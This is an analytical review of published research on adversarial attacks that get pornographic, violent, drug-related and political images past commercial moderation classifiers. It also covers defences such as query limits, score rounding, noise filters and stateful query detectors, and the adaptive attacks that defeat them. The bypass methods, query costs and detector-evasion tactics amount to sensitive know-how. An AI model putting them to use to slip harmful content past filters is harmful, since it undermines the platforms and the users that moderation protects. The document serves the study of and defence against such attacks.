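*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) tested the Boundary Attack, which uses only a model's output labels, on Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognition models. Some of the successful perturbations were as small as those that fooled public ImageNet networks, but Clarifai's models were generally harder to fool.

### Nudity, drugs and gore on Clarifai

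In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attacked two Clarifai models that customers used for moderation. The "Not Safe for Work" model gave a score for nudity, and the Content Moderation model sorted pictures into categories such as drugs, gore, suggestive, explicit and safe. Each model's scores added up to one.

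Their method also estimates a gradient from differences between scores, but it changes groups of pixels instead of adding noise everywhere. The researchers divided the colour values into random groups, raised and then lowered each group's values together, and assigned the same estimated slope to every value in the group. The estimate is crude because brightening may help the attack at one pixel and hurt it at a neighbouring one, but it needs only two queries per group.

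For the nudity test, Bhagoji and colleagues collected 30 pictures from the internet that they considered clearly unsafe and that resembled Clarifai's own sample images. Clarifai flagged 21 of them. The attack got 16 of these past the model at first, and four more after the researchers adjusted it for the five failures, for a final bypass rate of 95.2 percent. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average, which would cost about 55 cents at the price Ilyas and colleagues quote. Clarifai's first 2,500 queries were free, enough for about ten pictures.

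This test is the most relevant to moderation, but it is small. Even if the 21 pictures had been a random sample, the true bypass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 percent to almost 100 percent. A real attacker would also adjust and try again after the first round, but doing so means the 95.2 percent reflects persistence as well as the method. Clarifai had also missed nine of the 30 pictures before any attack. Including those, 29 of the 30 were ultimately rated safe.

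The attack by Bhagoji and colleagues needed about a fiftieth of the queries that Ilyas and colleagues used with access to full scores. This is probably partly because a nudity detector has only two possible answers, so the attacker doesn't have to steer towards one label among a thousand. Bhagoji and colleagues also allowed a slightly larger change to the image.

Many of the altered pictures only just passed. The researchers show three examples from the nudity model, each of which took 810 to 1,600 queries. The originals had nudity scores of 0.76 to 0.88, and the altered versions scored 0.36 to 0.45. A site that blocked everything above 0.5 would have published all three, while one that sent everything above 0.3 to a reviewer would have caught them. An attacker who knew about the lower threshold could have continued the search, but that would have taken more queries and perhaps damaged the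 pictures more.

The results for the Content Moderation model consist of ten examples, with no success rate. Nine changed from "drugs", "gore" or "suggestive" to "safe", with scores of 0.55 to 0.79. The tenth changed from "drugs" to "explicit", which a filter would normally also block. In the best-known example, a photograph of a white drug and a syringe went from a "drugs" score of 1.0 to a "safe" score of 0.67 after 197 queries. A person can still easily see what the altered image shows.

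In a Wall Street Journal story that covered the drug experiment, reprinted by Business Standard in 2019, Clarifai said that its engineers knew of the study but declined to say whether it had updated its system. A Facebook spokesman also said in the story that most users who tried to trick its image recognition used rudimentary methods. The closest example in circulation to a computed perturbation was a fake profile photograph with tiny white dots across the face. Engineers at the security company ZeroFOX suspected the dots were meant to fool a filter, but weren't certain. Researchers who studied disguised pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media in 2018 found no computed perturbations among the advertisements.

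### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Providers could hinder these attacks by limiting queries, but ordinary limits were far too high to matter. In 2019 Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the full-score attack's 11,550 queries would take less than seven minutes, and the label-only attack's 2.7 million would take 25 hours. A limit strict enough to stop an attack of 228 queries would also stop most paying customers. Attackers can reduce the number of queries further by searching less of the picture, as Li and colleagues later did when they changed only the region containing the person.

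The website that receives the picture can't limit these queries. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker with a customer account can prepare the picture on the provider's service, then upload only the finished version to any site that uses the same model.

Hiding or rounding the scores hinders these attacks more. In the two-pixel example, noise a tenth as strong would give scores of 0.2025 and 0.1975 for the first pattern. Both round to 0.20, so the estimated slope is zero. When Bhagoji and colleagues tested rounding on a network that classifies handwritten digits, two-decimal scores cut the success of their attacks from nearly 100 percent to at most 28 percent, even after they enlarged the changes between queries so that the rounded scores would differ. They knew of no provider that rounded its scores for this purpose, and warned that it would inconvenience customers who need precise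 numbers.

Google's SafeSearch returned one of five likelihood words instead of numerical scores, which should have protected it better than Clarifai's models. But the results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that hiding scores makes attacks more expensive without preventing most of them. When attackers could see only the top label, the median number of queries was about 230 times as high as with all scores, yet 90 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Several thousand dollars per picture would deter almost any spammer, but perhaps not someone who needs to get only one picture through. Hiding scores also does nothing against transfer attacks, which don't use them.

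### Spotting runs of similar queries

Gradient estimation is easy to notice because the attacker keeps sending almost the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for this pattern. A small network converts each query into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. The detector stores the lists for each account and measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 closest earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the provider cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag only 0.1 percent of ordinary training images sent in random order.

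They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, against an attacker who saw only labels. The method of Ilyas and colleagues needed about 325,000 queries for each adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures.

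Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector. Their most effective disguise used a second network to redraw each query so that it looked different but kept its label. The disguised attack succeeded 76 percent of the time and triggered 97 detections per success. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught it only 12 times, so most of the protection came from comparing images by appearance.

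An attacker could also avoid detection by sending enough unrelated pictures before each alarm to push the earlier queries out of the provider's store. The researchers estimated that if the provider kept the last 10,000 queries from each account, sending these extra pictures would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500 at Google's prices. Storing the queries would cost the provider less than a cent per user per month.

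The defence looks weaker against the attack on Clarifai's nudity model. At one detection per 51 queries, an attacker who sent 228 queries would lose only four accounts. Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that rely on labels without scores, and warned that a service that returns scores may be harder to protect. Their detector therefore works best when the service also hides its scores, which forces the attacker to send far more queries.

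The detector also depends on accounts being costly to open. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised it for this and for working only on small pictures, and proposed comparing short fingerprints of queries instead. Blacklight stores the fingerprints from all users together, so opening new accounts no longer helps an attacker. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raised attack success from almost zero to almost 100 percent against four such detectors, including both of these, by adapting the attacks to the detectors' reactions. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports a newer detector that also stopped this adaptive attack, and that caught unmodified attacks after about 20 queries on average. Blacklight also looked secure until someone designed an attack for it, so the newer detector still needs to be tested against an attack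 designed for it.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that detectors based on similarity may also raise false alarms on harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. Moderation customers send many near-duplicates, including video frames and popular images that users repost. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a customer who submits a million pictures would set off about a thousand alarms, and the real rate could be much higher because that threshold is based on pictures in random order.

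This kind of detector cannot catch transfer attacks, because they leave no run of queries to find. Chen and colleagues suggested combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on several other networks. In their test, this training cut the error rate under one standard transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 percent, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. A moderation service mostly judges unaltered pictures, so the training could easily cause more mistakes than it prevents.

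## Moderation detectors from five cloud providers, tested in 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues based their bypass rate for Clarifai's nudity model on 21 pictures, and most other attacks on commercial services had targeted image labeling rather than moderation. Li and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, tested moderation services from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft Azure. They call these services detectors because they assumed each one locates objects in a picture before judging it. They had only black-box access, so they could not check this assumption. Their study first appeared in January 2019, and a security journal published it in 2021.

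### What the services flagged before any attack

The researchers picked 300 pictures by hand from Google's and Baidu's image searches: 100 pornographic, 100 violent and 100 of politicians, whom three of the services could recognise. They reduced each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, sent them to the services without adversarial changes, and kept only those that a service clearly flagged. The table gives the number kept out of each 100. A dash means they tested no such service.

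| Provider | Pornography | Violence | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 | 32 | 45 |
| Google | 90 | 30 | – |
| Amazon | 84 | – | 57 |
| Alibaba | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Azure | 54 | – | – |

These numbers probably understate what the services would have caught. The researchers discarded pictures that Alibaba referred for manual review, for example, although a site following that recommendation would have had someone check them. Even so, Azure's 54 is poor for pictures a person had chosen as plainly pornographic. The low counts for violence may be due to the variety of violent scenes, as the researchers suggest. Detection of pornography seems to have improved since then. Alecci and colleagues found that Google, Amazon and OpenAI flagged 91 to 98.5 percent of unaltered pornographic pictures in 2026, although they used a different collection.

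The test included no harmless pictures, so Baidu's 95 could mean that it had a better model or just that it flagged anything showing a lot of skin. Flagging that broadly would also make a service look more robust, because an attack would have to lower its scores further before a picture passed.

Keeping only flagged pictures left some very small samples. Only 30 violent pictures remained for Google, so each one changes the bypass rate by more than three percentage points. An attack that got 24 of them past the detector has a measured bypass rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. The services were also tested on different pictures. Google's 30 may have been the most blatant of the 100, while Alibaba's 67 must have included some that Google had not clearly flagged.

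Before the attack, Google clearly flagged 30 of the 100 violent pictures and Baidu flagged 32. One attack got none of those 30 past Google, but about 28 of the 32 past Baidu. Including the pictures that each service had not clearly flagged to begin with, 70 of the 100 got past Google and about 96 got past Baidu.

### Four ways of altering a picture

Li and colleagues used five simple edits: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, greyscale, added brightness and binarisation. Binarisation makes every pixel black or white and imitates grey by varying how densely the black pixels are packed.

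Their other three attacks change only the part of the picture that most affects the detector's output. To find it, the researchers used semantic segmentation, in which a neural network labels every pixel with a type of object. For pornography and violence they selected the person, and for politicians the face, which they located with Baidu's free face-detection service. They also tried Baidu's detector for disgusting images, but those have no typical subject to select.

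The simplest of the three attacks overwrites randomly chosen pixels on the person, changing more of them if a few are not enough. Li and colleagues call it the single-pixel attack, although "scattered pixels" would be more accurate. The name comes from an experiment by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. In that experiment, changing one random pixel often fooled networks on very small pictures, but larger pictures took around 50.

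In local search, the attacker alters individual pixels on the person, compares the resulting scores, and keeps the changes that lower the score most. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan devised the original version, which changed about 0.5 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. It tended to select the pixels with the most influence on the network's output, though it had no access to the gradient. However, it could give pixels values outside the range from 0 to 255, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Li and colleagues kept the values within range and saved their pictures as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly, because JPEG compression undid some of the attacks. A website that recompresses uploads before checking them might therefore have caught some of the pictures that passed in this test.

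Boundary search adapts the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Li and colleagues started from a picture with the person painted over in the average colour of the background, so that the detector had nothing to flag, instead of from pure noise. They then restored the original pixels in batches as long as the service still classified the picture as normal.

### Why the person matters more than the background

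The researchers first tested the idea on 100 photographs of animals. When they painted the entire background white, the free network VGG16 misclassified 80 percent of the pictures, ResNet50 58 percent, InceptionV3 38 percent and Baidu's animal classifier 40 percent. The background therefore affects classification. But Baidu's classifier and InceptionV3 still got about 60 percent right, so an attack that changes only the background will often fail. When the researchers turned a limited number of pixels white, Baidu's classifier made more mistakes if those pixels were on the animal than in the background.

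Part of this advantage comes from the density of the changes. Suppose an attack changes one pixel in 25, and the person fills a quarter of the frame. Spreading the changes evenly over the picture alters 4 percent of the person's pixels, while confining them to the person alters 16 percent. The overall PSNR may be about the same, but the confined attack does much more damage to the features that the detector needs.

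In one exception, when the researchers only brightened pixels, choosing them at random from the whole picture worked better than choosing them from the animal. They suspected that some brightened background pixels had come to resemble the animal. To check this, they gave background pixels the animal's average colour, which fooled Baidu's classifier more often than brightening them. An attacker can therefore confuse a classifier by damaging the subject or by making the background look like it. Boundary search makes the subject look like the background instead, by painting the person in the background's colour.

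### Results by provider

The table shows the percentage of clearly flagged pictures that got past each detector. A dash means the researchers did not run the attack.

| Detector | Simple edits (best of five) | Scattered pixels | Local search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pornography** | | | | |
| Baidu | 100 | 13 | 34 | 79–85 |
| Google | 100 | 59 | – | 98 |
| Alibaba | 100 | 12 | 19 | 96 |
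| Amazon | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| Azure | 100 | 91 | 54 | 79–85 |
| **Violence** | | | | |
| Baidu | 100 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Google | 100 | 0 | – | 80 |
| Alibaba | 100 | 49 | 72 | 78 |
| **Politicians** | | | | |
| Baidu | 100 | 96 | 60 | 82 |
| Alibaba | 100 | 86 | 46 | 98 |
| Amazon | 100 | 84 | – | – |

The two ranges reflect a contradiction in the paper, which gives 79 percent for Baidu and 85 percent for Azure in one table and the reverse in another. Most of the dashes mark attacks that could not be run, so they are not evidence that a service resisted. Amazon's free allowance was too small for the two searches, and Google did not provide the numerical score that local search needs.

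Baidu and Alibaba resisted scattered pixels well on pornography but not on violence, while Google showed the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the Chinese companies faced stricter rules on pornography, while Google paid more attention to violence and terrorism. This is possible, but Google clearly flagged fewer violent pictures than either Chinese service, and boundary search got 80 percent of those past it. Scattered pixels may have got none past it just because the few pictures it flagged were easy to recognize as violent.

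Local search distorted the pictures least. Every pornographic picture it got past a detector had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original above 0.9. Baidu's violence detector had flagged 32 pictures, and local search got all of them through by changing an average of 38 of the 50,176 pixels in each.

Boundary search had high success rates, but it badly damaged some of the pictures. It succeeded 96 percent of the time against Alibaba's pornography detector, with an average PSNR of 17 decibels and an SSIM of 0.52. In the median successful picture, 8,244 pixels still differed from the original, about 16 percent of the frame. The attack paints over the person, so some of those pixels may have covered the content that made the picture pornographic. The researchers did not ask viewers what they could still see in the altered pictures.

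In another version of the paper, Li and colleagues apply a stricter test, counting a pornographic picture as having passed only if the attack restored more than 80 percent of its pixels. By that rule, boundary search still got about 80 percent of the pictures past Azure and Google, but only about 40 percent past Baidu and Alibaba. These stricter figures better measure how often the attack produces a usable bypass.

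### The 100 percent for simple edits

In the paper, the most successful of five simple edits defeated each detector about 100 percent of the time. Impulse noise reached 100 percent on all of them because the researchers kept adding noise until the picture passed. Alecci and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring each edited picture to keep a minimum similarity to the original.

The pornography detectors of Google, Amazon and Azure all failed at a lower noise density than Hosseini and colleagues had needed, on average, to change Google's labels completely. Baidu's and Alibaba's detectors tolerated more noise. Google's failure confirmed Hosseini and colleagues' inference that noise could defeat its content filter. But the test pictures were small, and even light impulse noise lowers a picture's signal-to-noise ratio below 20 decibels.

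Binarisation got 88 to 100 percent of the flagged pornographic pictures past the detectors, but the researchers acknowledge that it makes the content much harder to see. It also got 90 to 100 percent of the pictures of politicians through, which is a real failure of the detectors because the faces in the published examples are still easy to recognise. Increasing the brightness got 55 to 100 percent of the pornographic pictures through, but often only at levels that badly degraded the picture.

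Gaussian noise gives a fairer measure of simple edits, because the researchers don't describe strengthening it until it worked, and they judged the resulting pictures to be of good quality. Depending on the provider, it got 2 to 56 percent of flagged pornographic pictures past the detectors, along with 43 to 56 percent of flagged violent pictures and 45 to 76 percent of flagged pictures of politicians. Converting pictures to greyscale worked for only 0 to 22 percent of the pornographic ones, but it got 84 percent of flagged violent pictures past Baidu, whose model may have relied on colours such as blood red.

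Goodman and Wei had found Amazon's labelling service much more resistant to simple edits than its rivals, but Amazon's moderation detector did not have the same advantage. Gaussian noise got 46 percent of flagged pornographic pictures past it, slightly fewer than the 54 percent at Google and 56 percent at Azure, but far more than the 2 percent at Baidu and 3 percent at Alibaba. The robustness of one of a company's image products is apparently a poor guide to the robustness of another.

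### What noise filters did

Li and colleagues could test only one defence from outside, the noise filtering that Hosseini and colleagues had proposed for labelling services. They applied either a blur or a median filter to the altered pictures before sending them. The table gives the bypass rates for pornography, in percent, in the order no filter / blur / median filter.

| Edit | Amazon | Alibaba | Azure | Baidu | Google |
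|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 100 / 98 / 8 | 100 / 61 / 7 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 46 / 22 / 37 | 3 / 10 / 42 | 56 / 20 / 40 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 54 / 38 / 43 |
| Binarisation | 98 / 79 / 98 | 88 / 48 / 88 | 88 / 16 / 88 | 100 / 22 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Brightness | 100 / 98 / 94 | 96 / 98 / 97 | 100 / 34 / 30 | 55 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 97 / 97 |
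| Greyscale | 11 / 11 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 22 | 22 / 10 / 16 | 0 / 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 / 4 |

The median filter worked very well against impulse noise on Amazon and Alibaba, but had little or no effect on the attack's success rate elsewhere. The main reason may be that the researchers could add more noise to get past a filter. The pictures that got past the blur on Azure, Baidu and Google contained almost twice as much noise as before. Doubling the density of impulse noise doubles the mean squared error, which lowers the PSNR by three decibels. So the blur forced the attacker to damage the picture more, although the success rate does not reflect this. The paper does not explain why extra noise failed to get past the median filter on Amazon and Alibaba.

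Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon processed images before labelling them. If its moderation service had already applied something like a median filter, adding another should have made much less difference than the fall from 100 to 8 percent. Whatever protected Amazon's labelling service was probably missing from its moderation service.

Filtering sometimes made moderation worse. The median filter raised the bypass rate for Gaussian noise on Alibaba from 3 to 42 percent. The greyscale results suggest that the filters removed something the detector needed, perhaps the fine texture of skin. Greyscale pictures contain no added noise to remove, yet either filter raised their bypass rate on Alibaba from 0 to 22 percent. Li and colleagues say that filters lower the detectors' accuracy somewhat, but they give no figures for unedited pictures that were filtered, which would have shown how much of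 the harm came from filtering alone.

Binarisation turns a mid-grey area into about half black and half white dots, which a blur averages back to something close to the original grey. A median filter picks the middle value, which is still either black or white. The blur therefore cut the bypass rate from 88 to 16 percent on Azure and from 100 to 22 percent on Baidu, while the median filter changed neither rate. Google missed every binarised picture with either filter.

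The brightness results on Azure are harder to explain. Both filters cut the bypass rate from 100 percent to about a third, but neither should undo a brightness change, because adding the same amount to every pixel also adds it to the average and the median. Microsoft may have changed its model between tests, or the filters may have helped the model detect the images in some other way.

Neither filter worked against all five edits. With either one in place, on every service, at least one edit still got 97 percent or more of the flagged pornographic pictures through. If the attacker wants a good picture and uses only Gaussian noise or greyscale, whichever works better, the blur lowers the bypass rate from 46 to 22 percent on Amazon, from 56 to 20 percent on Azure and from 54 to 38 percent on Google. But it raises the rate from 3 to 22 percent on Alibaba and from 2 to 5 percent on Baidu.

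A provider could instead check the original and both filtered copies, and flag the picture if the detector flags any of the three, though Li and colleagues did not try this. The bypass rate for each edit could then be no higher than the lowest of its three figures. For Gaussian noise, that means at most 2 or 3 percent on Baidu and Alibaba and 20 to 38 percent on the others. The provider would have to classify three pictures for every upload, and would probably flag more harmless ones.

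The researchers also tested the filters on their other attacks. The median filter cut the success rate of scattered pixels to less than 5 percent on pornography and halved it on violence and politicians, while the blur had almost no effect. The researchers think the median filter exposes more skin colour in pornographic pictures but mostly makes the others blurrier. The median filter stopped local search completely because it erased the small changes that the search relies on comparing. Boundary search lost only about 10 percent of its success. In a large painted-over area, most of a pixel's neighbours are also painted, so the median is still the paint colour.

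### Few queries, even without exact scores

Successful searches took at most 2,820 queries. Median counts ranged from 50 to 618 for local search and from 240 to 1,710 for boundary search, depending on the service and the type of content. At the prices the researchers recorded, the most expensive successful search would have cost about $1.62, but they paid nothing because they stayed within the providers' free allowances. These counts leave out failed attacks, so the average cost per successful image would be higher, especially where the success rate was low.

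The original Boundary Attack needed far more queries because it kept refining the image until the change was hard to see. Li and colleagues left the background untouched from the start and often stopped while thousands of pixels still looked wrong. A usable attack can therefore take far fewer queries than a nearly invisible one.

Returning less precise results gave only partial protection. Google reported likelihood in words, which ruled out local search, but boundary search requires only a pass or fail result. It got 98 percent of flagged pornographic pictures and 80 percent of violent ones past Google, with medians of 660 and 540 queries respectively. Amazon and Alibaba returned rough scores instead of exact probabilities, and both searches still worked on Alibaba.

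Li and colleagues also wrote that adversarial examples transfer poorly to complex detectors, but they report no test of their own. A few months later, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found otherwise in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. The team, which included researchers at Baidu's X-Lab, altered 100 explicit pictures using a single free ImageNet network, without sending Google any trial versions. Google's SafeSearch then rated 31 to 35 percent of them likely or very likely to be adult content. It flagged 57 to 62 percent when the pictures were altered with two older transfer methods.

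The method evens out the responses in one of the network's middle layers, so that no feature stands out for later layers to use. Image classifiers trained for different purposes tend to detect similar simple features, which is probably why the attack also worked on Google's detector. The attacker doesn't need a free pornography model. Goodman had considered the scarcity of such models an obstacle to these attacks. Jia and colleagues changed no colour value by more than 16 out of 255, which keeps the PSNR above 24 decibels and leaves a much cleaner picture than impulse noise does.

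Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the providers they had tested and say they received very active and positive acknowledgements. They mention no specific fix and did not repeat the tests, so it is unclear whether any provider changed its service as a result.

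## Disguised pornographic advertising on Chinese social media, 2018

For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected pictures that spammers had already posted, whereas in the tests described so far, researchers altered the pictures themselves. Most advertised pornographic videos, websites or apps, and a few promoted gambling or drugs. Each combined a sexual image with the seller's contact details. The spammers disguised the pictures because the platforms banned explicit ones.

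An advertiser can visibly disguise a picture as long as it still attracts viewers and the contact details remain readable. These two needs limit how much the advertiser can hide, and the researchers designed their detector, Malèna, to exploit them.

### Four million pictures from two platforms

The pictures came from Baidu Tieba, a network of discussion forums, and Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. From mid-March to mid-July 2018, a program continually checked the latest 150 posts in each of Tieba's 63 most active forums to find advertisements before anyone deleted them, and collected 3,813,888 different pictures. Weibo spammers preferred the comments under popular microblogs, where the researchers collected another 228,810 pictures in July and August.

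Malèna found 4,353 disguised advertisements among these 4.04 million pictures, or about one in 930. Tieba had 3,395 of them, but they made up a larger share of pictures on Weibo (0.42 percent) than on Tieba (0.09 percent). These shares probably overstate how common the advertisements were on each platform, because the researchers searched the busy pages that spammers favour.

Of the 4,353 advertisements, 3,981 shared their sexual content with at least one other. The largest campaign used 1,325 advertisements, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture with different disguises. That picture accounts for more than a quarter of the collection, and the three largest campaigns together account for 56 percent. The figures below therefore partly reflect the habits of a few groups of spammers, and are less certain than a sample of this size would suggest.

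### How Malèna finds an advertisement

Malèna first checks each picture for contact details, because the researchers found them in all 250 disguised advertisements they had gathered by hand. It discards any picture that has neither text nor a QR code, a square barcode that phones can scan. A free neural network finds the text. QR codes were harder to detect because some spammers had redrawn them so that the messaging app WeChat could read them but common scanning programs could not. Malèna therefore looks for the three matching corner marks that every QR code needs, without trying to read the code.

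Next, Malèna uses Mask R-CNN, another free network, to draw a box around each person and mark which pixels inside the box belong to the body. It crops each box and passes it, with the marking, to a second network that classifies the region as explicit or not. Malèna flags the picture if at least one region is explicit.

Finally, Malèna sends the flagged picture to four existing detectors: the moderation services of Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and a free model from Yahoo. It reports the picture as a disguised advertisement only if at least one of the four misses it.

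The researchers tested Malèna on 500 pictures they had labelled by hand, half of them disguised advertisements. It flagged 233 pictures, of which 212 were advertisements, a precision of 91 percent. It found 212 of the 250 advertisements, a recall of 85 percent. It missed 38, including 26 in which the network did not find the text at the first step. The 21 false alarms included comic-book pictures, athletes, and photographs of hands and feet.

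The precision figure is a poor guide to Malèna's performance on the four million collected pictures. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other pictures in the test, or 8.4 percent. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms in the full collection, yet it flagged only 4,353 pictures. The researchers describe the test pictures as a random sample, but these must have been harder to classify than the rest of the collection, or someone must have removed false alarms from the results. The researchers call the advertisements "confirmed" but do not describe how anyone confirmed them.

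### Why judging each person separately helps

A classifier given the whole picture also processes the contact text, the coloured strips around it and any background noise. Cropping the picture to each person removes most of this. Marking which pixels belong to the body helps further, because the classifier can give less weight to the rest of the crop. Advertisers can still disguise the body itself, but they have to do so in every region that shows explicit content, which makes the advertisement less attractive.

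Li and colleagues' attacks used the same idea in reverse, concentrating the damage on the person because it did the most harm there. Malèna has no special protection against such damage, but it works on the advertisements because spammers usually leave part of the explicit content fairly clear.

The researchers did not test the same classifier with and without the regions, so it isn't clear how much the regions contributed. The type of network probably doesn't explain Malèna's advantage over Yahoo's model, because Malèna's classifier is a ResNet-50 and, according to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, Yahoo also adapted its model from a ResNet-50. But the two models were trained on different pictures, and the choice of harmless pictures strongly affected Malèna's performance. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores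 a random explicit picture higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.64 when the harmless training pictures were all of celebrities, 0.72 with pictures of women in casual clothes, and 0.94 with athletes, single body parts and items of clothing. Malèna apparently needed many examples of harmless bare skin to learn what makes a picture pornographic.

### What the spammers did to the pictures

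The researchers sorted the disguises into seven types. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some advertisements used several.

| Disguise | Advertisements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion (covering part of the body, for example with stickers) | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture, such as a brick-wall pattern | 132 | 3.0% |
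| Transparency, usually over another picture | 46 | 1.0% |

All the disguises except occlusion closely resemble the simple edits that Hosseini and colleagues, Goodman and Wei, and others tested on labelling services. Noise was by far the most common, and laboratory tests had also found it highly effective. Occlusion was the second most common, although the earlier tests had largely ignored it. It is also the hardest to judge, because if a sticker covers the only explicit detail, a service that rates the picture as merely suggestive may be right, even though viewers know what is under it.

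According to the researchers, 816 advertisements combined at least three disguises. That is 18.7 percent of the collection, although the paper gives 19.8 percent. The counts also imply that at least 88 advertisements had none of the seven disguises. The table lists 5,897 uses of disguises, and the 816 advertisements account for at least 2,448 of them, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 advertisements. A detector may have missed the undisguised pictures as it misses some ordinary pornography.

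The detectors might also have missed some of the advertisements without their disguises, but the researchers could not check because they did not have the originals. In a separate test, they therefore applied five of the disguises, at four strengths each, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and ran the results through Google's service and Yahoo's model. All five made the pictures harder to detect. Noise had most of its effect at the lowest strength, while blur and transparency worked much better when they were strong. Both detectors worked well on pictures rotated by 90 degrees but poorly on tilted ones, perhaps because their training pictures included few that were tilted.

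The researchers also examined the first layer of Yahoo's model. Noise and texture added false edges, while blur and transparency weakened the real ones. This matches what Goodman and Wei saw in VGG19. Both findings are based on visual evidence, but this one is more relevant here because Yahoo's model was built for moderation.

### Failures that the four detectors shared

Every detector missed most of the advertisements.

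| Detector | Advertisements flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (free model) | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

The paper gives 30.9 percent for Google, but 1,310 of 4,353 is 30.1 percent. It doesn't specify which of Google's likelihood labels or which Yahoo and Clarifai scores counted as detections, so the ranking of the four systems could change with different thresholds.

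Baidu's result is surprising because Baidu also ran Tieba. At least 588 of the 1,546 advertisements that its service flagged must have come from Tieba, since only 958 of all the advertisements came from Weibo. Baidu was selling a service that could detect hundreds of the advertisements on its own forums. Tieba may not have used that service on uploads, or may have set a higher threshold to avoid blocking harmless pictures.

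A website could try to catch more advertisements by using all four detectors and blocking whatever any of them flags. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the share of advertisements that escaped all four would be the product of their miss rates:

$$0.699 \times 0.645 \times 0.603 \times 0.715 \approx 0.19$$

Combining the detectors helped. Together they caught 64 percent of the advertisements, while the best one alone caught 40 percent. About 1,550 advertisements, or 35.6 percent, still escaped. If the detectors' errors had been independent, together they would have caught 81 percent, and only about 850 advertisements would have escaped.

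This could happen even if the detectors had different designs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the advertisements are lightly disguised and half heavily disguised, and that each detector catches 60 percent of the light group and 10 percent of the heavy group, or 35 percent overall. If the detectors' errors are independent within each group, all four miss $0.4^4$, or about 3 percent, of the lightly disguised pictures and $0.9^4$, or 66 percent, of the heavily disguised ones. The average is 34 percent, close to the real figure. Differences in how well the spammers disguised their pictures could therefore explain nearly all of the shared failures. Similar training pictures or network designs could also explain them, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

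Other commercial AI services often fail on the same examples. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three services on each of eleven collections of images, speech or text. On one collection of faces, the services misjudged the person's emotion in 28, 34 and 39 percent of pictures. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 4 percent of the pictures, but they were all wrong on 15 percent. Difficulty alone could explain such results only if about a quarter of the examples were several times harder than average. All three services also failed on some pictures that people easily agreed on, so human difficulty is only part of the explanation. Toups and colleagues could not test whether the services shared training data.

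They also found that updates did little to fix the mistakes the services shared. When one service improved, only 10 percent of the mistakes it corrected were on examples that both competitors had also got wrong, although such examples made up 27 percent of its mistakes before the update. More accurate models may share more of their errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found for language models. A website adding a second detector therefore has to test how often it catches what the first one misses, since overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

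Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the four detectors' false alarms, but suppose each wrongly flags a different 1 percent of harmless pictures. With one advertisement in every 930 pictures, a site would wrongly flag about 37 harmless pictures for each advertisement.

### What the selection leaves out

Malèna reported only advertisements that at least one of the four detectors had missed, which makes each detector look worse than it was. The number of advertisements that all four caught is unknown, but if it were 1,000, including them would raise Google's detection rate from 30 to 43 percent and Yahoo's from 40 to 51 percent. The share that escaped all four would fall from 35.6 to 29 percent.

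However, the same selection makes the detectors' failures look less correlated. With the extra 1,000 advertisements, only 8.5 percent would escape all four detectors if their errors were independent. The actual share would be more than three times that, whereas in the published figures it is less than twice the share expected from independent errors. The evidence that the detectors failed together is therefore stronger than it appears, but there is less evidence that each one performed badly.

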